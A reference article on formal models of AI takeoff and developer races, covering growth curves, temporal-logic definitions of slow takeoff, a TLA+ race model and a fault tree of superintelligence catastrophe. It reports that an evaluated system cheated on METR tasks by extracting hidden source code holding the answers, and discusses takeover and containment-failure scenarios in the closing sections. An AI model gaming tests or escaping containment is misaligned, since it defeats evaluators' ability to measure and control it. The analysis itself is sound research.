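# Formal and executable models of AI takeoff and of races between AI developers

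## From a verbal claim to a model that can be checked or run

Formal models of AI takeoff use logic, mathematics or computer code to restate claims first made in prose about how fast artificial intelligence will improve once it helps to build its own successors. Takeoff is the period in which AI capability rises from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond it. Related models cover races between AI developers and how competition affects their caution. Computer scientists, economists and game theorists have all contributed. Some models are lists of logical conditions that a program can check exhaustively, some are equations or simulations that produce dates, and some are games between rival firms. Most start from one of two claims.

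### Good's intelligence explosion

The older claim comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, and by implication that one could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

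The argument describes a loop without specifying how much better each machine is than its designer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sketched three outcomes that depend on the size of this improvement. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more thought than the last, so a machine that reinvests its gains soon almost stops improving, and a million artificial von Neumanns get little further than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI labour enters a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and the growth rate rises gradually to a higher level. In the third outcome, the machine turns its gains into better hardware and algorithms so quickly that it pulls away from everyone else.

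Good's argument also lacks a time scale for each round of improvement. Yudkowsky illustrates why this matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because the fission products release a small share of the neutrons after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had reached the same multiplication factor, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each round would have been shorter. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round for AI the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one system to its improved successor.

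"Better" also needs a measure, and the choice of measure can affect whether progress looks linear or exponential. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially.

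Before his 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines, Good (1962) had already noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

### Racing and safety

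The other claim is that developers who race each other will cut safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the reasoning in ordinary words. Careful development takes more time and money than careless development, so if being first to market is worth a lot, each company has reason to spend less on safety than it would without rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), summarizing an earlier game by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, adds that when a firm cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, it encourages its competitors to do the same.

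Askell and colleagues give conditions that the one-sentence version omits. Being first may not be an advantage, since a late entrant can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes. The race may have a finish line, or it may continue indefinitely, with companies trying only to stay ahead. In a race without an end, a wide lead weakens the leader's reason to trade safety for speed. Customers who can tell how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the company a reason to be careful even under competition. However, customers of advanced AI systems mostly cannot tell how safe they are. Some of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product.

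The sentence also doesn't specify which racer does the cutting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. In a theoretical paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until they deploy it.

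Some papers assume the claim from the start. A central assumption of *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. This is a reasonable way to study what follows from racing, but the argument cannot then be used as evidence that racers behave this way.

### Three kinds of model

Formal models answer different questions, and it helps to sort them by question.

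A logical specification is used to work out what can happen, and it need not include probabilities. It defines the possible situations, the steps that lead from one to another, and conditions that the resulting histories should satisfy. Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year, works well as such a condition because it specifies the order of two events. A model checker, a program that searches every reachable situation, can then look for a history that breaks a condition and print it.

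Growth equations and simulations are used to estimate how much AI will improve and when. A growth equation relates AI's rate of improvement to its current capability. A simulation computes many such relations together, step by step through time, usually because no one can solve them on paper. The result is a curve or a date that depends on every number put in.

Modellers use a game to work out what actors with given aims will choose. They specify the players and what each one knows, wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player would do better by changing only their own.

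The claim about racing raises a different question for each kind of model. A specification can be used to check whether any sequence of permitted steps ends with two companies deploying untested systems. An equation or simulation can estimate how many months a company gains by skipping the tests. A game-theoretic model can show whether a company that cares about profit would skip them, given that its rival faces the same temptation. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, because a specification may permit a disaster that no sensible company would bring about.

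### The working vocabulary

A toy race is enough to introduce most of the terms. Two laboratories each need ten steps to finish a system. Every month, each laboratory either tests its work and advances one step, or skips the tests and advances two steps but has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that ends the race for both.

The *state* is everything the model records about one moment, for example "A at step 4, B at step 6, no accident". A *trace* is one complete history, written as a sequence of states. For example, both laboratories start at zero, then A is at 1 and B at 2, and so on until one finishes or there is an accident. In Fudenberg and Koh's much richer game, the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and a moving threshold, the highest capability that is safe.

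A *parameter* is a number that the modeller sets before the run, such as the 5 percent. The parameters of the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019) include the number of development rounds, the extra speed of developers who ignore safety, the cost of following safety procedures and the probability of a setback.

*Calibration* means choosing parameters so that the model reproduces known data, as when someone picks 5 percent because it matches a record of past accidents. Forecasters use the word differently. They call a forecaster well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use this second sense in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, when they complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, because too few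 predictions have reached the date when they can be checked.

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a parameter to see how much the result changes. At a monthly risk of 5 percent, a laboratory that always skips the tests has about a 23 percent chance of causing an accident during the five months it needs. Raising the monthly risk to 10 percent increases that chance to 41 percent.

*Monte Carlo sampling* repeatedly draws the uncertain numbers at random. For example, one could run the race ten thousand times, each time drawing the monthly risk from a range of 1 to 10 percent, and count the runs that end in an accident. Yudkowsky recommended something close to this for the intelligence explosion. Nobody knows the true curve of returns, so he proposed starting with a space of possible curves, discarding the combinations that contradict history, and sampling from the rest.

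An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Skipping the tests is an equilibrium if each laboratory would rather run the risk than test alone and lose, even if both would prefer that both test. A game can have more than one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria in a middle range of risk, so even a fully specified game may not determine which will occur.

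*Verification* means checking whether the model does what its author meant. A coding error that lets a laboratory keep advancing after the accident is a failure of verification. *Validation* means checking whether the model matches the world, for example whether developers who skip tests really do finish sooner. Formalising a claim helps mainly with verification. Yudkowsky said that the more formal a theory is, the better people can agree on what it predicts while still arguing over whether it is true. He also pointed to macroeconomics, which has many formal models but is so loosely tied to experience that it is hard to tell which of them are even approximately right. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to validate influential takeoff models by attacking their assumptions and comparing their predictions with outcomes as these arrive.

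### Growth and doubling times

Arguments about takeoff often depend on the shape of a growth curve, and the easiest way to tell the shapes apart is to compare how long successive doublings take. In the table below, the first doubling always takes two years.

| Growth | Successive doubling times, in years | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2, 4, 8, 16, ... | about 2,000 years |
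| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | 20 years |
| Faster than exponential, not singular | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, ... | 5.9 years |
| Singular | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... | just under 4 years |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under exponential growth the doubling time is constant. In the remaining two rows it shrinks, but only in one of them do the doubling times have a finite sum. The sum of the series 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 (two divided by one, two, three, four and so on) eventually exceeds any number, so growth is faster than exponential but capability is finite at every date. The series 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 never adds up to more than four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. At that point the curve goes to infinity, which is called a finite-time singularity. Ord takes this example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers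 running on computers whose speed they kept doubling.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation must stop describing the world before the date of the singularity. The last two rows of the table are identical for the first two doublings, which is a bigger problem for forecasters. Ord argues that measurements over a limited stretch of the curve cannot show whether growth is heading for a singularity without a strong assumption about the curve's form.

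Progress can speed up and still be exponential. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a heavily redacted study of how much AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing the research. If the factor stayed at two, doubling times would halve once and then hold steady, which is still exponential growth. Growth would be faster than exponential only if the factor kept rising. Even so, Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

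### Time horizon and effective compute

Models of takeoff need something to measure, and two quantities turn up again and again.

The *time horizon* of an AI system is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A system with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself may take more or less time. METR popularized the measure with a chart. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the chart shows the horizon of leading systems doubling every four months. Seven doublings turn 16 hours into about 2,000, a working year. They take 28 months if each takes four months and 49 months if each takes seven, so a forecast built on the chart depends on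 which doubling time it assumes.

Measurement has become difficult, as METR acknowledges in the title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the system had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The tasks also tend to be ones that a computer can mark. Newsroom America reports that the November update added open-ended work, including the design of new evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Ord notes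 that even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

*Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its chips and also finds a method that needs half the computation for the same result, its effective compute goes up fourfold. A takeoff could come through growth in either hardware or software. In a *software intelligence explosion*, the hardware stays fixed and accelerating progress comes entirely from AI that improves AI software. Effective compute is easier to put into an equation than intelligence, but Ord doubts that even an unlimited amount would make today's kinds of AI system good at work that no one has a clear way to score. A model that tracks effective compute therefore supports conclusions about what an AI system can do only if it also includes an assumption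 about how extra compute affects performance.

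## Temporal-logic specifications of a takeoff and of a two-developer race

A logical specification does not need a measure of intelligence or effective compute. Such specifications usually use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what holds now, later or always. Engineers use these languages to check circuits, network protocols and safety-critical software. Searches for models of takeoff or of AI races in languages that a model checker can read, such as TLA+ and PRISM, found only games and economic models such as *To regulate or not*. The two examples below, a formula for Christiano's slow takeoff and a small model of a race between two developers, are therefore this reference's own.

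### Always, eventually and until

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 as a way to verify programs. Its formulas combine statements about a single state, such as "no accident has happened", with operators that range over time. Each formula is true or false of one whole trace.

| Written | Read | True of a trace if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds in every state from now on |
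| F p | eventually p | p holds now or in some later state |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state before that one |

In the toy race between two laboratories, "always no accident" is an invariant and "eventually someone finishes" is a liveness property. A finite history that ends in an accident is enough to refute the invariant. A counterexample to the liveness property must be infinite, because someone might still finish after any finite history. Model checkers present this infinite history as a short initial sequence of states followed by a loop that repeats forever.

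"Until" is the easiest operator to get wrong. The formula p U q requires p to hold until q occurs, and also requires q to occur eventually. If p is "no release" and q is "an audit", a laboratory that never audits and never releases violates the formula, even though "no release until an audit" sounds like only a prohibition in English. "Weak until" expresses the prohibition alone, because it also holds if q never occurs and p holds forever. Neither operator requires p to hold at the moment q occurs, so the laboratory may release at the instant of the audit. A similar loophole makes the obvious translation of Christiano's definition incorrect.

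### A formula for slow takeoff

In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes this definition and a companion prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. "Slow" is relative here, since a four-year doubling takes growth of 19 percent a year, while output growing at 3 percent a year needs about 23 years to double. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses "slow" only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

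Let Y(t) be world output at time t, measured in years. Two statements about the present moment capture the doublings:

- D4: Y(t) is at least twice Y(t − 4).
- D1: Y(t) is at least twice Y(t − 1).

Each compares the present with the past, so each becomes true at the moment when a doubling completes. The obvious translation of Christiano's sentence is then

(not D1) U D4

or in words: no one-year doubling has completed until a four-year doubling has completed.

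Now suppose output grows at 3 percent a year and then doubles within a year, as in the yearly sequence 100, 103, 106, 109, 113, 225. This is about as abrupt as a takeoff can be on this scale, so the formula should reject it. But output also rose from 103 to 225 over the last four years, so the jump completes a four-year doubling too. If output grows at a steady rate within the final year, D4 becomes true about seven weeks before D1, which satisfies the formula, and the jump counts as slow.

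This problem arises whenever output never falls. Output four years ago was then no higher than output one year ago, so if output has doubled over the past year, it has also doubled over the past four. D4 is therefore true whenever D1 is. The "not D1" half of the formula adds no constraint, and the formula reduces to F D4, which means that at some point output will have doubled over four years.

The repair is to compare the end of the long doubling with the start of the short one. Plain temporal logic has no way to say "a one-year doubling starts now", because it has no clock. Metric temporal logic adds one by attaching a time interval to each operator, so that F[0,6] p means "p within six time units" and F[1,1] p means "p exactly one unit from now". A one-year doubling starts now if D1 will be true in exactly one year, which gives

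(not F[1,1] D1) U D4

or: no one-year doubling starts until a four-year doubling has ended.

On the 3 percent path, the one-year doubling starts when the jump begins. Output has grown by only 13 percent over the previous four years, so no four-year doubling has ended by then and the formula is false, as it should be.

The other test is a curve that accelerates smoothly towards a singularity at date T, with output equal to 1/(T − t). Output doubles each time the remaining time halves, so the four-year doubling runs from eight to four years before T, and the first one-year doubling runs from two years to one year before T. The four-year doubling therefore ends two years before the one-year doubling starts, and the formula is true.

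Careful readers had already taken the definition this way. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, paraphrases it as a four-year doubling before the start of the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts used the same reading when it checked, for each doubling in the historical record, whether a doubling that took at most four times as long had finished before that doubling began. The flawed version, in which the longer doubling only has to complete before the shorter one does, appears in the title of a Metaculus forecasting question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). Its 45 forecasters put the chance at 61 percent. The sudden jump satisfies the title's wording if it is taken literally.

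### What the repaired definition counts as slow

Signal temporal logic, a relative of metric temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, can give a verdict a margin that measures how far the trace is from passing or failing. A natural margin here is the factor by which output grew in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts. On a path where growth only speeds up, the takeoff is slow if this factor is at least 2.

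| Path of world output | Growth factor over the preceding four years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent growth, then a one-year doubling | 1.13 | fast |
| 1/(T − t) | 3.00 | slow |
| 1/(T − t) to the power 1/3 | 1.65 | fast |
| Human output growing 3 percent a year, plus AI output tripling every year | 2.19 | slow |
| Human output growing 3 percent a year, plus AI output quadrupling every year | 1.67 | fast |

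The paths in the third and fifth rows count as fast under the definition, although nothing on them is sudden. A steady exponential in AI output can count as either fast or slow, even though people often use the definition as a proxy for whether AI progress will be gradual or come in a leap.

The last two rows follow an exchange under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes an economy with an AI part and a slower-growing remainder. The AI part starts so small that it barely affects world output until it is about to take over. One reply gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then starts when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI output was close to nothing, so total output has roughly doubled over those four years, and a little growth in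 human output makes the takeoff count as "slow". Under these assumptions, the boundary between slow and fast is AI output growing about threefold a year.

The commenter had once put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this definition, at 30 percent and had since moved to 40 or 50 percent, with almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary. The commenter thought AI output was then more than tripling each year, but expected several things to slow the takeoff, including complementarity, meaning that people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Another participant thought complementarity was weak enough to ignore. This disagreement is about economics, so specifying the "until" condition more precisely would not settle it. The commenter also expected some reasonable measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly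 on how they value AI's research work.

A recovery from falling output can also be misclassified as a fast takeoff. If a war halves world output and the economy recovers within a year, the recovery is a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, so the formula would classify it as a fast takeoff. AI Impacts found a milder case, in which world output fell between 1100 and 1300 and then doubled over the next 300 years. The 1,200 years up to 1300 contained no doubling, but the 1,200 years up to 1200 did, so the episode only narrowly avoided counting as an exception. Replacing Y(t) with the highest output reached so far removes such cases.

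If growth stays at 3 percent forever, the formula is false with the ordinary "until" but true with the weak one, so the weak version would classify a world without any takeoff as a slow takeoff. The ordinary version is still true of a world that settles at 20 percent growth and never has a one-year doubling. The formula implies a takeoff only if F D1 is added.

This ambiguity may have confused forecasters. An older question, Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), keeps Christiano's own wording, and in April 2025 its 221 forecasters gave it 57 percent. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters gave only 43 percent to any four-year doubling before 2050, although under the ordinary "until" the first event cannot happen without a four-year doubling. The gap could arise because different people answered the two questions, or because a doubling might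 come after 2050. But we would also expect it if some forecasters assumed that a one-year doubling will happen and considered only what would come before it.

By historical standards, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be rare but not unprecedented, which gives some support to his definition as a marker of unusual growth. AI Impacts found only two apparent exceptions to the pattern. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in 4,000 years or less before then, and it doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The data are firmer for the later period than for the earlier one, which coincides with the beginning of agriculture and has sparse records.

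Kokotajlo's objection concerns validation rather than verification, because it questions whether the formula describes what people care about. He argues that they care about the point of no return, after which humans have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this may come well before world output speeds up. Growth needs new products, factories and permits across the whole economy, whereas a political or military takeover might need only a few very capable and very expensive systems. Governments might also keep their best AI out of the market. He draws a parallel with European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. In a later comment, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate first, partly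 because AI products could reach the market much faster than earlier technologies did. If Kokotajlo is right, a world can satisfy the repaired formula and still have passed its point of no return before the four-year doubling began.

### Two developers and a stock of safety knowledge

The slow-takeoff formula is evaluated on one trace at a time. A model checker is more useful for finding a bad trace among many possible ones. Using one requires defining the race as a state and a list of permitted steps.

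Let two developers, A and B, have capability levels a and b, and let s be the level of safety knowledge, which both can use. All three levels start at 0 and can go up to 3. Each step raises exactly one of them by 1. The invariant, max(a, b) ≤ s + 1, is that neither developer gets more than one level ahead of safety knowledge. The safe limit moves, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game, but here only safety work moves it.

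In TLA+, a specification language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed, the race takes a few lines:

```
Init       == a = 0 /\ b = 0 /\ s = 0
AdvanceA   == a < 3 /\ a' = a + 1 /\ UNCHANGED <<b, s>>
AdvanceB   == b < 3 /\ b' = b + 1 /\ UNCHANGED <<a, s>>
SafetyWork == s < 3 /\ s' = s + 1 /\ UNCHANGED <<a, b>>
Next       == AdvanceA \/ AdvanceB \/ SafetyWork
Invariant  == a <= s + 1 /\ b <= s + 1
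```

The symbol /\ means "and", \/ means "or", and a prime marks the value of a variable after the step. A condition without primes, such as a < 3, is a guard, which must be true for the step to be possible. *SysMoBench* (2025) lists the usual parts of a TLA+ model as variables, a condition on their initial values, a relation between each state and the next, and properties that the system should have. Coding agents can now write such models, but *Specula* (2026) reports that the agents' models often misrepresent the system.

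The definition of Next doesn't specify which of the three steps to take, so the checker has to follow every step possible from each state. TLC, the standard checker for TLA+, starts from the initial state, computes every state one step away, then every new state two steps away, and so on. It tests the invariant on each state and records the path to it. In the race, it finds one state at the start, three after one step and six after two. One of those six, a = 2, b = 0, s = 0, breaks the invariant, so TLC stops and prints the history, in which A advances twice. Because the search goes outward one step at a time, no shorter counterexample exists.

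If the search continues instead of stopping, it reaches all 64 combinations of levels, 19 of which violate the invariant. Twelve of these have no safety knowledge (s = 0), and the other seven have s = 1 and a developer at level 3. Once s reaches 2, no violation is possible, because no developer can go above level 3.

The 64 states form 1,680 different complete traces, but the checker needs to visit each state only once, which takes much less computation than listing every trace. The number of states still grows quickly with the number of variables, and ten developers instead of two would give about 4.2 million. Apalache, another checker for TLA+, handles larger models by turning a question about many states into one set of constraints for a solver. Spin, a checker with its own input language, Promela, is designed for processes that have to coordinate. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*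 (2023) lists deadlocks and unexecutable code among the faults that Spin finds. In the race, the state in which all three levels are 3 would count as a deadlock because no further step is possible, although it only marks the end of the race.

If neither developer may advance beyond level s + 1, the guard on AdvanceA becomes a < 3 and a ≤ s, and likewise for B. The search then finds 45 reachable states, none of which violates the invariant.

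This result is modest because the new guard nearly restates the invariant. The invariant holds because the initial state satisfies it, an advance that obeys the guard cannot break it, and safety work only raises the limit. This kind of argument can be followed without a computer and covers any number of levels and developers, whereas the search covered only four levels and two developers. The TLA+ Proof System checks such arguments by machine.

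The argument assumes that safety knowledge, s, never goes down. If researchers can retract a finding, lowering s by 1, the invariant can fail in four steps without anyone breaking the rule. Safety work raises s to 1, A advances twice, and the retraction leaves A at level 2 with no safety knowledge. As long as s only rises, developers can safely rely on an old reading of it, because an out-of-date value is never too high.

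The invariant may not describe real AI development. It assumes that capability and safety knowledge can be measured on a common scale, that capability can safely exceed safety knowledge by one level but not by two, and that safety knowledge reaches both developers at once. It also doesn't specify who is harmed when it is violated. In *To regulate or not*, the unsafe developer loses its own gains in a disaster and its rivals are unaffected, which makes the race very different from one in which a single mistake harms everyone.

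### What a coalition can enforce

A counterexample shows that a violation is possible, but a careful developer would rather know whether it can prevent the violation. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that question, unlike linear temporal logic, which has no way to refer to the players. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) credits ATL's richer form, ATL\*, to Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman.

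The central operator is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ, where C is a group of players and φ is a property of traces. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) defines it to mean that the members of C have strategies that make φ true no matter what the other players do. If C is empty, the formula means that φ holds on every trace.

To apply this to the race, we assign each step to a player. Developer A controls step a, developer B controls step b, and a separate safety institute controls step s. In each round, every player offers its step or passes. If several players offer steps, a scheduler that belongs to no coalition picks one.

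| Coalition | Can keep the invariant for ever | Can bring someone to level 3 without breaking the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | no | no |
| A and the institute | no | no |
| A and B | yes | no |
| A, B and the institute | yes | yes |

A cannot protect the invariant alone, because B may advance twice while A does nothing. A and the institute together cannot protect it either, because the scheduler may pick B twice before the institute does any safety work. The two developers can enforce the invariant together, but only trivially, by never advancing. They cannot also guarantee that someone reaches level 3, because that requires safety knowledge of at least 2 and the institute may pass forever. All three together can guarantee both if the institute works twice while the developers wait, and one developer then advances three times.

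Small changes to the rules change the results in the table. For example, if the institute gets the first two moves, it can guarantee the invariant by itself, because safety knowledge is already 2 before either developer moves.

ATL is strict because a guarantee must hold no matter what everyone else does, even if another player's choices would be foolish or ruinous for that player. The negative result for A therefore means that A has no guarantee, but B may still have good reason to hold back. Equilibrium models of racing address what B would want to do.

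Checking ATL formulas is efficient. According to *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008), the original algorithms take time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. ATL* lets the user combine temporal operators freely inside a coalition's goal, but its worst-case checking time grows doubly exponentially.

### Fairness as a hidden premise

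The restriction on the developers protects the invariant. However, as the race is currently specified, the restricted model does not satisfy the liveness property F (a = 3 or b = 3), meaning that at least one developer eventually reaches level 3.

In TLA+, every step either follows Next or leaves all the variables unchanged, and the specification so far allows traces in which they stay unchanged forever. In one counterexample, both developers reach level 1 and stop there because no one does any more safety work. In another, safety knowledge rises to 3 but neither developer ever advances.

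A fairness assumption excludes such traces. In TLA+, weak fairness (WF) on a step means that the step is eventually taken if it stays possible. The property needs two such assumptions. Fairness on safety work ensures that s reaches 3, since that step stays possible until then. After that, nothing blocks A from advancing until it reaches level 3, so fairness on A's advance ensures that it gets there. Fairness on B's advance would work equally well in place of fairness on A's.

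In the unrestricted model, fairness on one developer's advance is enough to guarantee that someone finishes the race. With the rule that makes the race safe, this conclusion also requires assuming that safety research will eventually succeed, at least twice, if it remains possible. The assumption takes only a few characters to write in the specification, but it is a substantial empirical claim, since persistent work may not solve the field's hardest problems.

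It can also slip in unnoticed. *Intro to TLA+ for the LLM era*, a tutorial, gives the line on which TLA+ specifications are usually built:

```
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ WF_vars(Next)
```

The last term applies fairness to Next as a whole, so some step must happen as long as any step is possible. In this race, that is no weaker than requiring fairness on safety work in particular. Every level stops at 3, so a trace can have at most nine steps that change anything, and fairness requires all nine to happen, including the three steps of safety work. An author who copies the standard line therefore assumes that safety research succeeds.

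The result is also fragile, because adding a step unrelated to the race can break it. For example, if the specification includes a flag that flips each time the developers hold a meeting, the flag can flip forever while the levels never change. This satisfies the general fairness term, so the liveness property fails again. The author then has to write separate assumptions about safety work and the developers' advance, which a reader can see and dispute.

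Even when it is true, the property allows any delay, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A claim that matters to policy would need one, as in F[0,10].

### Random moves

So far every permitted step has counted equally, however unlikely. Probabilistic model checkers assign a probability to each step and compute how likely a property is to hold. Their logics replace "on every trace" with a threshold, such as "the invariant holds forever with probability at least 0.99", or with a query for the probability itself.

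In the unrestricted race, let each step be safety work with probability p, and let each developer advance with probability q = (1 − p)/2. Write v(a, b, s) for the probability that the invariant will at some point fail, starting from that state. It is 1 if the state already violates the invariant, and 0 once s is 2. In every other state it is the average over the next step:

v(a, b, s) = q · v(a + 1, b, s) + q · v(a, b + 1, s) + p · v(a, b, s + 1)

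The levels only go up, so one can compute the values backwards, starting from the states nearest the end. The table gives every value needed. Swapping a and b does not change a state's value.

| State (a, b, s) | Three moves equally likely (p = 1/3) | Safety work half of all moves (p = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 5/9 | 3/8 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 14/27 | 11/32 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 10/27 | 3/16 |
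| (1, 0, 1) | 8/27 | 17/128 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 16/81 | 17/256 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 64/81 | 19/32 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 169/243 | 119/256 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 386/729 | 17/64 |

For example, the final entry for p = 1/3 is 2/3 × 169/243 + 1/3 × 16/81 = 386/729. The invariant therefore fails with probability 53 percent if the three moves are equally likely, 27 percent if safety work makes up half of all moves, and 77 percent if p = 1/5.

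These numbers assume that each move is independent of everything that came before, so no developer speeds up because its rival is ahead. Most people would reject that assumption for a race. With p = 1/2, a single developer who made all the advances would break the invariant with probability 3/8, or about 38 percent. The risk with two developers is lower because the same number of advances is split between them, which keeps both at lower levels, and because the model leaves out the effects that are supposed to make competition dangerous.

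A Markov decision process relaxes the assumption by leaving some choices to a decision-maker and the rest to chance. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe how a checker can verify a property of such a process and compute the best strategy for controlling it. In the race, safety work can stay at one move in three while a decision-maker chooses which developer makes each of the other moves. The invariant then fails with probability 52/81 (64 percent) if the leader makes all of them, and 104/243 (43 percent) if the laggard does.

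The PRISM-games extension of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, lets several players make such choices simultaneously or in turn. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes a temporal logic for PRISM-games that covers both players with directly opposed aims and equilibria among players with different aims. A version of the race in this language would have to specify each developer's aims.

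In this model, a laggard who catches up lowers the risk only because it takes moves away from the leader. In the experiment on falling behind, laggards made unsafe choices, which corresponds more closely to taking moves away from safety work. If race pressure cuts the share of moves that go to safety work from a third to a fifth, the risk rises from 53 to 77 percent.

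## Fault trees and influence diagrams of takeoff arguments

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards. The analyst asks which failures would have to combine to produce it, then asks the same about each of those failures. A model checker instead works forwards from an initial state to every state reachable from it. Risk analysts have long used fault trees for nuclear power plants. Fault trees are useful for checking whether the steps of an argument together support its conclusion, but not for estimating how fast a takeoff would be, because they don't represent time.

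### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by self-improving AI. It begins with a "seed AI" that builds better successors until one of them is a superintelligence, significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. The top event is a major global catastrophe that the superintelligence causes. An AND gate joins six conditions, all of which are necessary:

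1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Further down, the tree has OR gates, where one failure is enough. For example, the seed AI could be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else. Emulation has its own AND gate, since someone must scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and simulate the result.

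Probabilities pass upward through the gates. If the events below a gate are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, while an OR gate multiplies the probabilities that each event does not happen and subtracts the result from 1. Two independent events with probabilities of 50 and 40 percent therefore give 20 percent at an AND gate and 70 percent at an OR gate.

The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter a great deal, and Barrett and Baum describe one gate both ways. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, then restate this as an AI taking off *and* the resulting superintelligence escaping. Only the AND version fits their definition of containment, because an AI that takes off but stays locked up has no decisive strategic advantage. This kind of ambiguity is easy to miss in prose,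 but coding the tree exposes it because the coder has to choose one gate.

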